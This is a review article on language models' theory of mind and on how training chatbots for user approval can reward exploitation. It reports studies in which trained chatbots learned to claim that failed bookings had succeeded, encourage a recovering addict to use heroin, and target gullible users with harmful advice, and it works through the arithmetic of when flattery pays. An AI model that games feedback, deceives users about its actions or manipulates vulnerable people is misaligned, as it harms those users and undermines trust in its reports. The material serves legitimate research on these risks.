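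It is hard to judge models' general skill from these scores. Several reasons can fit the same message, and a human reader with only the transcript would also get many of them wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that having to record a thought may sharpen or polarise it, and that people can report only thoughts they are conscious of. The participants were also doing short paid tasks, often about travel, food or study, which is rather different from writing to a chatbot when lonely. The study is good evidence that current models often miss the particular thought behind a message, but weaker evidence about whether they can recognise a broad state such as loneliness. A model's stated guess may also understate what it has inferred, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found with stereotypes.

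### What the private thoughts are good for

Models predicted what users would say next more accurately when given the users' thoughts. Jin and colleagues had the same three models write the user's next message, and scored its similarity to the real one from 0 to 100. The average score was 21.6 with the conversation alone and 30.6 with the thoughts added, a relative gain of 41.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, by 14.2 points.

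One of their examples resembles the case of the lonely user. Someone asked how to manage anxiety, and the chatbot answered each message with some sympathy and another question. The user privately noted, "It always ask me questions". Without this note, all three models predicted that the user would keep answering or say that nothing came to mind. With it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini correctly predicted that the user would complain. A chatbot that tries to prolong a conversation with constant questions can evidently drive people away, and it could use their private reactions to determine when to change its approach.

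Even so, 30.6 out of 100 is a low score. People keep many of their thoughts to themselves, so predicting well also requires guessing which ones they will voice. For example, a user who was learning the piano thought a reply had too many bullet points. Gemini predicted that the user would complain about the formatting, but the user didn't.

The notes also helped with training. Jin and colleagues picked out replies that had disappointed users and had a model rewrite them using what the user had privately thought. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with direct preference optimisation, which makes each rewrite more probable relative to the original without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, the win rate adjusted for style rose from 22.5% to 48.1%. This is a gain of 25.6 percentage points,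 which the paper reports as "+25.6%".

Most of that improvement didn't depend on private thoughts. When the researchers based the rewrites on users' follow-up messages instead, the win rate reached 43.6%, so the thoughts added 4.5 points. Part of those 4.5 points may come from having more examples, because the notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction and the messages only 450. Arena-Hard measures how well a model follows instructions, so a higher score doesn't show that the trained model became better at reading people.

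### Answering questions about a mind and acting on the answer

A model can identify what someone believes but fail to use it when predicting what they will do. In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß measured this in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, using very short stories in which a character lacks some piece of information. One example is a shopper who picks up a packet and can't see that the food inside has spoiled. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what such characters did and didn't know 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what they would do next only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. The model seems to have answered as if the character knew what the reader knows.

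Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score from 28.9% to 63.2%, so much of the failure came from not using information the model could already state. But in a harder test, where characters' states change from scene to scene, Saxena and colleagues gave the models correct tables of those states, and Llama still got only 22.0% of the questions right. Worked examples improved Llama's predictions of behaviour in the short stories but made it worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

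If the same gap exists in conversation, a chatbot might correctly conclude that a user is lonely and then ignore this in its reply. But that would protect users only weakly, because an operator could put the reminder in the system prompt. The experiments also covered only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and some evidence suggests that the gap narrows in larger ones.

That evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026), in which models had to make others believe something instead of answering questions about beliefs. A typical goal was to make Liam believe that Ava was in the break room when she was somewhere else. The model couldn't tell Liam anything, so it had to control what he saw by moving people and objects between rooms. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models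 to outperform the 40 human participants, who had first passed two simple screening tasks.

Each task also had a version in which the model only answered questions about a finished story. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 80.7% of the question versions but produced the required beliefs in only 47.5% of the active versions. GPT-5, the strongest model, passed 76.8% of the question versions and 79.5% of the active ones. For this kind of task, at least, it acted on its understanding about as well as it reported it. GPT-5 is also older than GPT-5.4, which struggled with users' private thoughts.

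All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a positive signal for alignment. The signal is rather fragile, since they also note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. On the other hand, the characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious. The tasks involve beliefs about rooms and objects, so they don't measure how well a model could influence someone's feelings.

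### Whether better theory of mind helps users

Developers have good reason to want models that understand people, since such models should be more helpful. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested this assumption on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using four methods that raise scores on story tests. Two were prompts, such as an instruction to take the other person's perspective, and two were forms of fine-tuning.

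In simulated conversations about mathematics, coding and document editing, no method produced a statistically significant improvement. Results were better for emotional support, where each of the two prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of counselling conversations, with clear gains in empathy and listening. But fine-tuning lowered Llama's score for ethical conduct by as much as 0.40 points and, on one of the two sets of conversations, slightly lowered its safety score. Gong and colleagues don't establish why. The fine-tuning may have taught Llama something undesirable about people, or it may just have eroded some of its earlier safety training.

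They also asked 100 people to pick a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis, and talk it over with the chatbot for three rounds. In each round, participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions, and they showed no significant preference for any version.

This weakens the claim that users are missing out because chatbots have too little theory of mind, at least of the kind these methods supply. It is less reassuring about exploitation, because participants ranked the replies but nobody measured whether the replies had influenced them. And if a higher score on stories doesn't make a chatbot noticeably more helpful, we can't conclude from a low score that it is harmless.

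### A teacher that can see the user's state

Stories written for tests look little like conversations with users, so researchers have begun to build training data that resembles those conversations. Real transcripts are of limited use because they don't record what the user was thinking. A teacher model that writes better replies for them has to guess the user's thoughts, and it passes its mistakes on to the model it teaches. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this guessing by using invented users.

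They begin with a persona p, a description of someone's background and character, and a situation that gives this person a reason to ask for help. A language model then generates each turn of the conversation in three steps:

s_t ~ π_state(· | p, s_{t−1}, H_{<t})

m_t ~ π_user(· | p, s_t, H_{<t})

a_t ~ π_oracle(· | p, s_t, H_t)

The sign ~ means that the left side is a sample from the distribution on the right, and H_{<t} is the conversation before the user's t-th message. In the first line, the simulator updates the user's hidden state s_t, which includes slow-changing traits such as values, short-lived states such as mood, and unmet goals. In the second, it generates the user's message m_t based on that state. In the third, the teacher, which Wang and colleagues call the Oracle, generates the reply a_t from both the hidden state and H_t, the conversation including the new message.

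Suppose the persona is a retired teacher whose current state is loneliness and embarrassment about it. The simulator might have him ask for a soup recipe for one. The Oracle is given his state, so it might provide the recipe and mention that the soup is easy to double if he'd like to invite someone. The student, which is the model Wang and colleagues want to improve, receives only the conversation, both in training and afterwards. It is trained to make the Oracle's reply more probable. To imitate the Oracle well over thousands of conversations, it has to learn the signs that tend to accompany each state.

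There is a limit to what the student can learn this way. If x is what it can see and y a reply, the best it can do is match

q̄(y | x) = E_{s ~ q(· | x)} [ q(y | x, s) ],

which is the Oracle's behaviour averaged over all the states that could lie behind the same conversation. If 70 of every 100 simulated users who ask for soup for one are lonely, and the Oracle suggests company only to them, then the ideal student suggests company 70% of the time. It can't tell which users are the lonely ones if their messages are identical. Training of this kind makes better use of the evidence in a conversation but can't add any.

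Wang and colleagues used 289 personas and had GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the Oracle. They trained three small open models on 8,244 examples, including 3,312 dialogues. The rest were questions and answers about the simulated users. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.4% to 56.8% on a benchmark that tests whether a model's replies respect preferences the user stated or hinted at earlier, and the gains for the three models ranged from 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points. Qwen also improved from 31.0% to 44.0% on questions about what a story character believes, and Llama-3.1-8B improved from 18.5% to 43.3%, but OLMo-3-7B got worse by 8.2 points.

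They also trained Llama on each kind of example separately. With dialogues alone, its score for respecting preferences in its replies rose from 24.5% to 66.0%. With questions and answers alone, the score fell slightly, to 22.7%, although the model became much better at picking the right answer about a user from a list. This seems to be another case of a model inferring what a user prefers without acting on it, and it suggests that models learn to act on their inferences mainly from examples of someone doing so.

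Nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to real people. Wang and colleagues say their tests don't establish how the trained models would perform in sustained conversation with users. They want models that support people's long-term goals. They did not test for manipulation, but they warn that systems built to infer goals, beliefs and feelings could also enable targeted persuasion, dependency and unwanted profiling.

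### Simulated users that rate the assistant

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) also aims to make assistants more helpful, but it uses the user's hidden state differently. Developers increasingly train assistants on conversations with simulated users, and they need to measure how satisfied the simulated user is. Usually a second model judges this. Naous and colleagues instead trained the simulator to produce a private assessment before each message. The assessment contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed instructions, a label for the user's reaction and a few words of feedback.

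Users had not recorded any such verdicts, so the "private thoughts" in this training data are guesses by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It produced 238,636 verdicts after reading about 136,000 real ChatGPT conversations, including what the user said next. When Jin and colleagues tested a preview version of the same model on a similar task, its guesses about users' reactions scored 2.87 out of 5. What people type is also a poor guide to how pleased they are. Gemini found praise in only 1.26% of the ChatGPT turns, whereas 72.2% of the private reactions that Jin and colleagues collected were plainly positive.

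The simulators nevertheless learned something about real satisfaction. Naous and colleagues had them rate 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing that people had already rated. Their ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the size of the simulator. For the same models without this training, only told to act as users, the correlation was 0.24 to 0.34. A correlation of 0.4 is useful, but it leaves most of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

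A simulated user's ratings were enough to train an assistant. The researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, converse with the simulated user and rewarded it with the average of the ratings. Its answers met 28.8% of the requirements on a checklist for realistic tasks before training and 41.4% afterwards. Training with an external judge instead gave almost the same result, 41.1%, but took more than twice as much computation.

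The assistant in this set-up gets better at whatever the simulated user's number measures, which here is how well the assistant did. A company that wanted longer sessions could instead train the simulator to predict whether the user will keep talking, and reward the assistant with that prediction, leaving the rest of the procedure the same. With Mind2Dialogue, a company could instruct the Oracle to keep the retired teacher chatting instead of encouraging him to invite someone round. The student would then learn to recognise the same signs of loneliness but respond to them by keeping him talking. Both changes would rely on the same skill of reading the user, but neither group of researchers tried them, so how well they would work is unknown.

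### How much protection inaccuracy gives

The modest scores give some reason to think that models read people too poorly to exploit them. A chatbot that offers companionship to everyone who asks for a soup recipe will irritate people who only wanted the recipe, and some of them will stop using it. Influence that depends on identifying a specific private doubt at a specific moment seems out of reach for models that score below 3 out of 5 on such thoughts. Correctly guessing what someone thinks is also different from predicting how much a reply will change their mind, which Shen and colleagues tested separately.

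But a model can increase its reward by exploiting users even if it reads their thoughts and feelings with low accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that offering company adds 0.2 to a model's reward when the user is lonely and subtracts 0.1 when he isn't. Making the offer then raises the average reward as long as more than a third of the users who receive it are lonely. The model only needs to sort users well enough to exceed that threshold, which doesn't require inferring why a user is lonely or what he thought of its last message. Nobody has measured how well current chatbots sort real people this way.

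A chatbot also has more information than the models in these tests, because it can adjust after every answer, while they usually got one attempt at each guess. Wrong guesses can do harm too, like the unwanted reassurance that Cheng and colleagues described.

The inaccuracy is also unlikely to last, because developers have good reason to fix it: it makes chatbots less helpful. For example, a model that can't tell an anxious traveller from a confident one gives both the same checklist.

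## Why optimising for approval can reward exploitation

A model that can only roughly tell which users are lonely may still raise its reward by treating those users differently, depending on where the reward comes from. If users rate replies right after reading them, a reply can earn a good rating by being useful or by changing the user's mood or beliefs.

### Two ways to raise one number

Suppose a user in state s, lonely and unsure whether to call a friend, writes a message x. The model sees x but not s, and writes a reply y. The reply leaves the user in a new state s′, which might be better informed, comforted or more attached to the chatbot. The user then gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and training adjusts the model to raise

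J = E[ r(y, s′) ], where s′ depends on both s and y.

Here r is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and E is the average over users, messages and replies. The reply affects r directly, because the user is rating it, and indirectly, by changing s′, the user's state while rating it.

Let u be the approval the same user would give after learning how things turned out and thinking it over. Since r = u + (r − u), the average reward is the average of u plus the average error in people's ratings. A model can raise J with replies that deserve approval or with replies that people overrate, and the training algorithm receives only the total. The formula makes u look better defined than it is. A person's considered view may also depend on what the chatbot has told them, which is a problem for alignment methods in general.

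Feedback gaming means getting positive feedback by influencing the person who gives it instead of serving that person well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the incentive to win approval by any available means, and lists reasons why users overrate replies. People like to have their views confirmed, often give a rating before any harm appears, and can't see everything a chatbot does. For example, a user who is told that their flight is booked may well approve the reply before finding out that it isn't.

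A model can learn to exploit people without intending to, because training reinforces a high-scoring reply whether it was good advice or a soothing half-truth. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say that a system might need advanced causal reasoning to exploit its source of reward, but might also manage without it. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the idea that "competence often precedes comprehension".

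### An invented example with 2% vulnerable users

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, meaning they tend to approve of flattery that harms them and to dislike honest advice. (Williams and colleagues used the same percentage in an experiment with simulated users.) The model can write an honest reply or a flattering one. Ordinary users approve of the honest reply with probability 0.8 and the flattering one with probability 0.2. For vulnerable users, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9.

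If the model is honest with everyone, its average approval is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790. If it flatters everyone, the average falls to 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214. A model that couldn't tell its users apart would therefore learn to be honest. But if it could identify every vulnerable user and flatter only them, its average approval would be 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802, the highest possible with these two replies.

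Real models have to guess. Let q be the probability that the current user is vulnerable, given the conversation so far. Flattery has the higher expected approval when

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.3q + 0.8(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > 0.5. The model gains 0.6 by flattering a vulnerable user and loses 0.6 by flattering an ordinary one, so it only has to be right more often than wrong.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users are vulnerable, and that 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of ordinary users show some cue, such as repeatedly asking for reassurance. Then 180 vulnerable users and 98 ordinary users show it. A user with the cue is vulnerable with probability 180/278, or about 0.65, so flattering users who show it earns more approval on average than being honest with them. If the cue is less specific and 5% of ordinary users show it, the probability falls to 180/670, or about 0.27, and honesty earns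 more approval on average.

| How the model behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.790 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.214 |
| Flatters only the vulnerable users | 0.802 |
| Flatters users with the cue (1% of ordinary users show it) | 0.795 |
| Flatters users with the cue (5% of ordinary users show it) | 0.771 |

Training begins to reward exploitation when the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary users who show the cue, falls below about 1.8%. A model that improved from 5% to 1% would cross that threshold even though nobody had changed the objective or the users. The company would see approval rise from 79.0% to 79.5% and might reasonably think the product had got slightly better.

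A model's poor inference about people's thoughts and feelings protects them only until that inference improves. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) partly supports this. It describes 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on approval from simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful replies. In one setting, the model had to infer from a user's writing style whether they wanted validation, and larger models learned to exploit such users more (a rank correlation of 0.81 between size and exploitation). In another, the prompt cast the model as a therapist and stated each user's vulnerability, and larger models exploited users less (−0.84). The larger models seem to have been better both at noticing subtle signs and at responding carefully to explicit warnings. The support is only partial because the therapist role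 alone removed the link between size and exploitation.

### Feedback tampering and shifting users

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the system receives. When developers learn a reward function from human feedback, the system may be able to influence that feedback, which is called feedback tampering. In one of their examples, a program is meant to collect diamonds on a grid, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, so a program that maximises its current reward function can score higher by avoiding the user and continuing to collect rocks.

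They analyse such cases with causal diagrams like the one that linked the lonely user's attachment to the model's reward. If a diagram has no path from the system's action through the feedback to its reward, the system can't gain from tampering with the feedback. But a path doesn't establish that tampering would increase the reward, which also depends on probabilities like those of approval in the invented example.

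Williams and colleagues call it "gaming" when a model exploits the way someone already judges, and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. The model in the invented example only games its users, because their probabilities of approval stay fixed. A chatbot that gradually made ordinary users dependent on flattery would be tampering.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a related effect on whole populations. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better, but also by driving away readers who are hard to predict or narrowing the interests of those who stay. Such shifts aren't always bad. An effective collision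 alarm also changes its own data, because it prevents the crashes it predicts.

They built a simple game to find out when a learning system exploits such a shift. In each round, a program could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. They set it to consider only the current round, so it should never have made the trade, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer procedure that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs began to make the trade, though the points were worth the same as before. Each program's behaviour depended on a single adjustable number, so it could hardly have planned anything, but selection kept the copies that happened to make the trade.

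In a simulated news service, the same outer procedure made click predictions more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only with recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, a threshold similar to the one in the invented example. Krueger and colleagues wrote the simulation so that seeing an article always increased interest in its topic. The experiment therefore shows which training methods exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real readers.

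Later work on recommenders studied methods that companies were beginning to use. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but a fourth article, on national politics, will probably interest only Alice. Its recommendations may also change these unrecorded interests. In their simulation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users clicked more reliably on content that matched their new views.

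Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders that optimise over different lengths of time. The one trained for long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point, where they were easier to satisfy. A short-sighted recommender did the same, but less strongly. They point out that a system could score well on a standard engagement measure even if it completely overwrote someone's preferences, provided the person stayed engaged. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. These recommender studies show that the incentive can work on simulated people, but they don't show that it has worked on real ones.

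### Users and paid annotators

Williams and colleagues mention several reasons for companies to train on user feedback: it costs nothing to collect, satisfied users tend to use a product more, and it allows a model to adapt to each person. Ratings from paid annotators reflect the tastes of people who may be nothing like the user.

One advantage of anonymous annotators is that the model normally knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply, whereas with user feedback the person who gives away the cue also rates the reply. Suppose that 2% of annotators are vulnerable as in the invented example. The model can learn a lot about a lonely user from their message but nothing about the annotator, so q stays at 0.02 whatever the message contains. Honesty gets 0.790 and flattery 0.214, and reading the user better doesn't change either score.

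The advantage disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves, as some companies have them do, because their messages reveal something about them. Anonymity also doesn't protect against weaknesses that most annotators share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for such a weakness in public reward models, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

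Annotators may prefer replies that support whatever the user seems to believe, even if they don't lean towards either side of a debate themselves. The reward model then learns to favour agreement with users on both sides. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, since that person holds the misconception behind the question. If they are right, user feedback would encourage sycophancy even in a model that couldn't tell one user from another.

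### Approval, engagement and sales

An approval objective at least relies on people's judgments, whereas an engagement objective measures what they do, such as how long they stay or how often they return. People can dislike a conversation and still continue it. The lonely user, for example, might stay because the chatbot made him feel guilty about leaving. He would give that message a thumbs-down, but it would improve the engagement figures. However, an engagement objective also penalises a chatbot for driving people away by annoying them, even if they would never have rated it.

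A sale depends on a decision made at one moment, so if the reward is a subscription, a reply that raises the chance of signing up scores well even if the person regrets it a week later, unless the company also counts cancellations. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how a shopping recommender could learn to maximise sales by shifting people's preferences to their detriment, even if nobody intended it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalisation, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts someone's wishes in commercially valuable directions while seeming only to serve them. Both papers argue that this could happen, without measuring whether it does.

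The period over which a company adds up the reward also matters. If it rewards each reply separately, a model gains nothing from making a user dependent over several months, though it can still gain from flattering him now. If it rewards total use over those months, the model may gain from giving up some reward early, much like the programs that gave up half a point. Optimising for reward over long periods is technically difficult, however. When Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than optimising over one or two, though better methods could change that.

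### Where the argument can fail

An incentive affects a model's behaviour only if the model learns to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the learning method would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. The arithmetic in the invented example shows only that an incentive is present.

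The training method strongly affects whether a model learns to exploit users. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to the same message and learn from the differences in score. If all five replies were honest, the model had no flattering reply to learn from. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained chatbots of similar size showed little or no exploitation. Williams and colleagues instead collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and the ten worst, so one unusual reply could have much more influence.

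The objection that training may not find the strategy therefore holds when a model practically never writes an exploitative reply and the method learns only from small samples of what the model already writes. The objection is weaker if mild flattery is common, because training can strengthen that flattery a little at a time. Checking a model's replies before training doesn't reliably show which case applies. Three of the models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, initially didn't exploit vulnerable users more than other users. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited vulnerable users more than the smaller models did.

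One might expect the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model to outweigh a gain of only 0.005 in average approval, but the penalty applies to each message separately. Shapira and colleagues start from the known solution for an ideally trained model,

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the starting model, r(x, y) is now the expected approval of reply y to message x, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Among users who show the more specific cue, flattery has an expected approval of 0.65 and honesty 0.48, a difference of about 0.18. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 5.9 for these users. If the starting model flattered them 10% of the time, the trained model does so 39% of the time. That most other users dislike flattery doesn't enter into the calculation.

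If the starting model flattered them only once in 10,000 replies, the same training would raise the rate to about 6 in 10,000. The penalty therefore protects people well when the starting model almost never writes the flattering reply and the optimisation is moderate. At β = 50, the formula gives 41% from the same start, though real training might never reach that rate because the model would rarely produce a flattering reply to learn from. The formula also treats every message independently, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Honesty learned from ordinary users could therefore carry over to vulnerable ones, but flattery learned from vulnerable users could also spread to ordinary ones.

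Many users also reward candour. Williams and colleagues accept that in conversations resembling therapy, a significant fraction of people may prefer a difficult truth to approval of something they know is bad for them. In the invented example, 98% of users prefer honesty, which protects everyone as long as the model can't tell users apart, but no longer protects the other 2% once it can. Vulnerable users are better protected when they reward candour themselves. Shapira and colleagues found that stronger selection for reward made answers less sycophantic on the questions where the reward models scored corrections higher.

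Having some very good honest replies to compare may matter more than how many annotators prefer honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators compare one agreeing reply with ten different corrections. They prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually well put. If annotators prefer the agreeing reply with probability p, the standard reward model scores it log(p / (1 − p)) higher than the correction. This difference is 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. The average is −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average even though most annotators preferred the agreeing reply in nine of the ten comparisons.

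The worked example allows only two replies, which leaves out the possibility of one that is both honest and warm. If 95% of vulnerable users approved of such a reply, flattering them would no longer have an advantage. Eshuijs and colleagues found some evidence that such replies exist. In their therapy setting, larger models earned high rewards with much less harmful advice, and asking the user a question tended to raise the reward. But a reply that avoids one kind of exploitation may still enable another, since a question can also keep a lonely person talking for another hour.

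## What happened when models were trained to please users

Williams and colleagues tested whether the incentive to exploit users changes how a chatbot behaves. They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, some or all of whom rewarded harmful replies. The chatbots had already been through safety training and rarely wrote such replies at first, but within a few rounds they wrote them regularly, without being instructed to manipulate anyone.

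### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Standard RLHF needs comparisons between two replies to the same message, but a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one reply. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labeled good or bad.

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to message x, let π₀(y | x) be the same probability for a reference copy of the model, and let

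ρ = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

KTO adjusts the parameters to raise σ(β(ρ − z)) for replies that got a thumbs-up and σ(β(z − ρ)) for replies that got a thumbs-down. Here z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference copy, and β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets how quickly σ flattens. This makes approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less probable, but has little further effect on a reply whose probability has already shifted a long way.

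In each round, Williams and colleagues labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the model's conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on these examples with one pass of KTO. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, since a company would probably release that one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the conversations. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average score weighted by the rater's probabilities, so a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9 would give a reward of 8.4.

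The rater's prompt described what the user wanted, which for some users with a spending problem was for the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable" because a harmful reply can win their approval. The researchers therefore wrote the vulnerability into the prompt themselves, and the experiment tested only whether the model would learn to exploit it during training.

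### Four settings and what the chatbot learned

In the therapy setting, users described one of twelve problems, including gambling, smoking, theft and social isolation. One user was a chef who had stayed off heroin since an overdose and was tempted to use it before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot said that using heroin again was a great idea. It also learned to stop mentioning the consequences of such behaviour, and sometimes advised users on how to carry it out.

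In the booking setting, the user wanted a table, a flight, a hotel room or a ticket, and the chatbot's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to act as if it hadn't tried to book, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all.

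Users in the advice setting were undecided about doing something harmful. One transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the trained chatbot told the patient to trust their gut. Another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. Users who went ahead reported a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well.

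The political setting is the closest example of a model inferring users' unstated thoughts. The questions looked neutral, but their wording suggested what the user believed. Llama already tended to agree with users before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views, including support for political violence.

These results are surprising because the method only samples replies and sorts them by rating, with no clever way to search for new behaviour. But the sorting is relative, so even if all the replies in a round are decent, the slightly more indulgent ones can still get the thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues likewise suggest that KTO may be good at picking up subtle changes that raise the reward.

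Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became considerably more harmful, although the researchers spent less effort tuning their training. A simpler algorithm that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. Models also behaved harmfully in situations they hadn't been trained on. For example, a chatbot trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

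Chatbots trained on approval won't necessarily all turn out like these. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments, which used a different training method, several safety-trained models showed little or no exploitation.

### Targeting 2% of users

Every user in those runs was gameable. That is a fair assumption for booking, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer sound advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed groups in which as few as 2% of users were gameable. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and behaved properly with the rest.

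The model could tell gameable users from others because each conversation began with notes like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep, covering the user's age, job, history and character. The notes on gameable users included traits such as following suggestions without question, while the notes on other users suggested independence.

Two test conversations differed only in whether the user, a man called Mateo, was gullible or independent. In both, he wrote that he had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and that he wanted to control his temper. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for recognising the damage and offered to help him look for the causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak, and that he should assert his dominance. The researchers ran a similar check on a version of the chatbot trained with 10% gameable users. When a user who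 had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to start, the chatbot advised against it, but it recommended the drug once the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on its guidance and took its words as absolute truth.

Notes that describe a user as easily convinced nearly reveal that the user is gameable, so the researchers tested four versions without such descriptions. In these tests, half the users were gameable instead of 2%.

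| What could reveal a gameable user | What happened |
|---|---|
| No notes, but fairly clear signs in the first message | The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |
| No notes, and first messages that are hard to tell apart | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing at first, because both groups began identically | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
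| Notes that differed only in favourite colour | It learned to exploit people who liked red, again faster than with the original notes |

The colour test shows that the chatbot only needs a feature that tends to accompany good ratings for harmful replies, not an understanding of vulnerability. Williams and colleagues suspect that calling a user gullible slowed the learning, because the description made a safety-trained model more careful. So a company couldn't prevent targeting just by deleting the word "gullible" from its notes about users.

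However, the tests with half the users gameable don't establish that a chatbot could find a rare group from faint signs. Suppose we treat harmful behaviour in the third test as the chatbot's guess that a user is gameable. The guess is right for 75% of gameable users and wrong for 20% of the others. If half of all users are gameable, a user it picks out is gameable with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.20), or about 0.79. If only 2% are, the probability drops to

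(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.07.

In the earlier invented example, flattery got more approval than treating the user well only when this probability exceeded 0.5. A chatbot with such weak evidence would get more approval by treating everyone well. Williams and colleagues also expected the 75% and 20% to change with the share of gameable users. They say in the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, that the incentive to target gameable users depends partly on how easy they are to identify. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that training can produce targeting when gameable users are easy to identify, and weaker evidence that it can do so when they are a small minority who look much like everyone else. A longer conversation or months of stored notes would make them easier to identify.

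### Safety data and filters

A company probably wouldn't train on approval alone, so the researchers mixed in two public collections of safety examples. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. One plausible reason is that general examples of good conduct don't contradict the specific lesson that certain users reward bad conduct, so a model can learn both.

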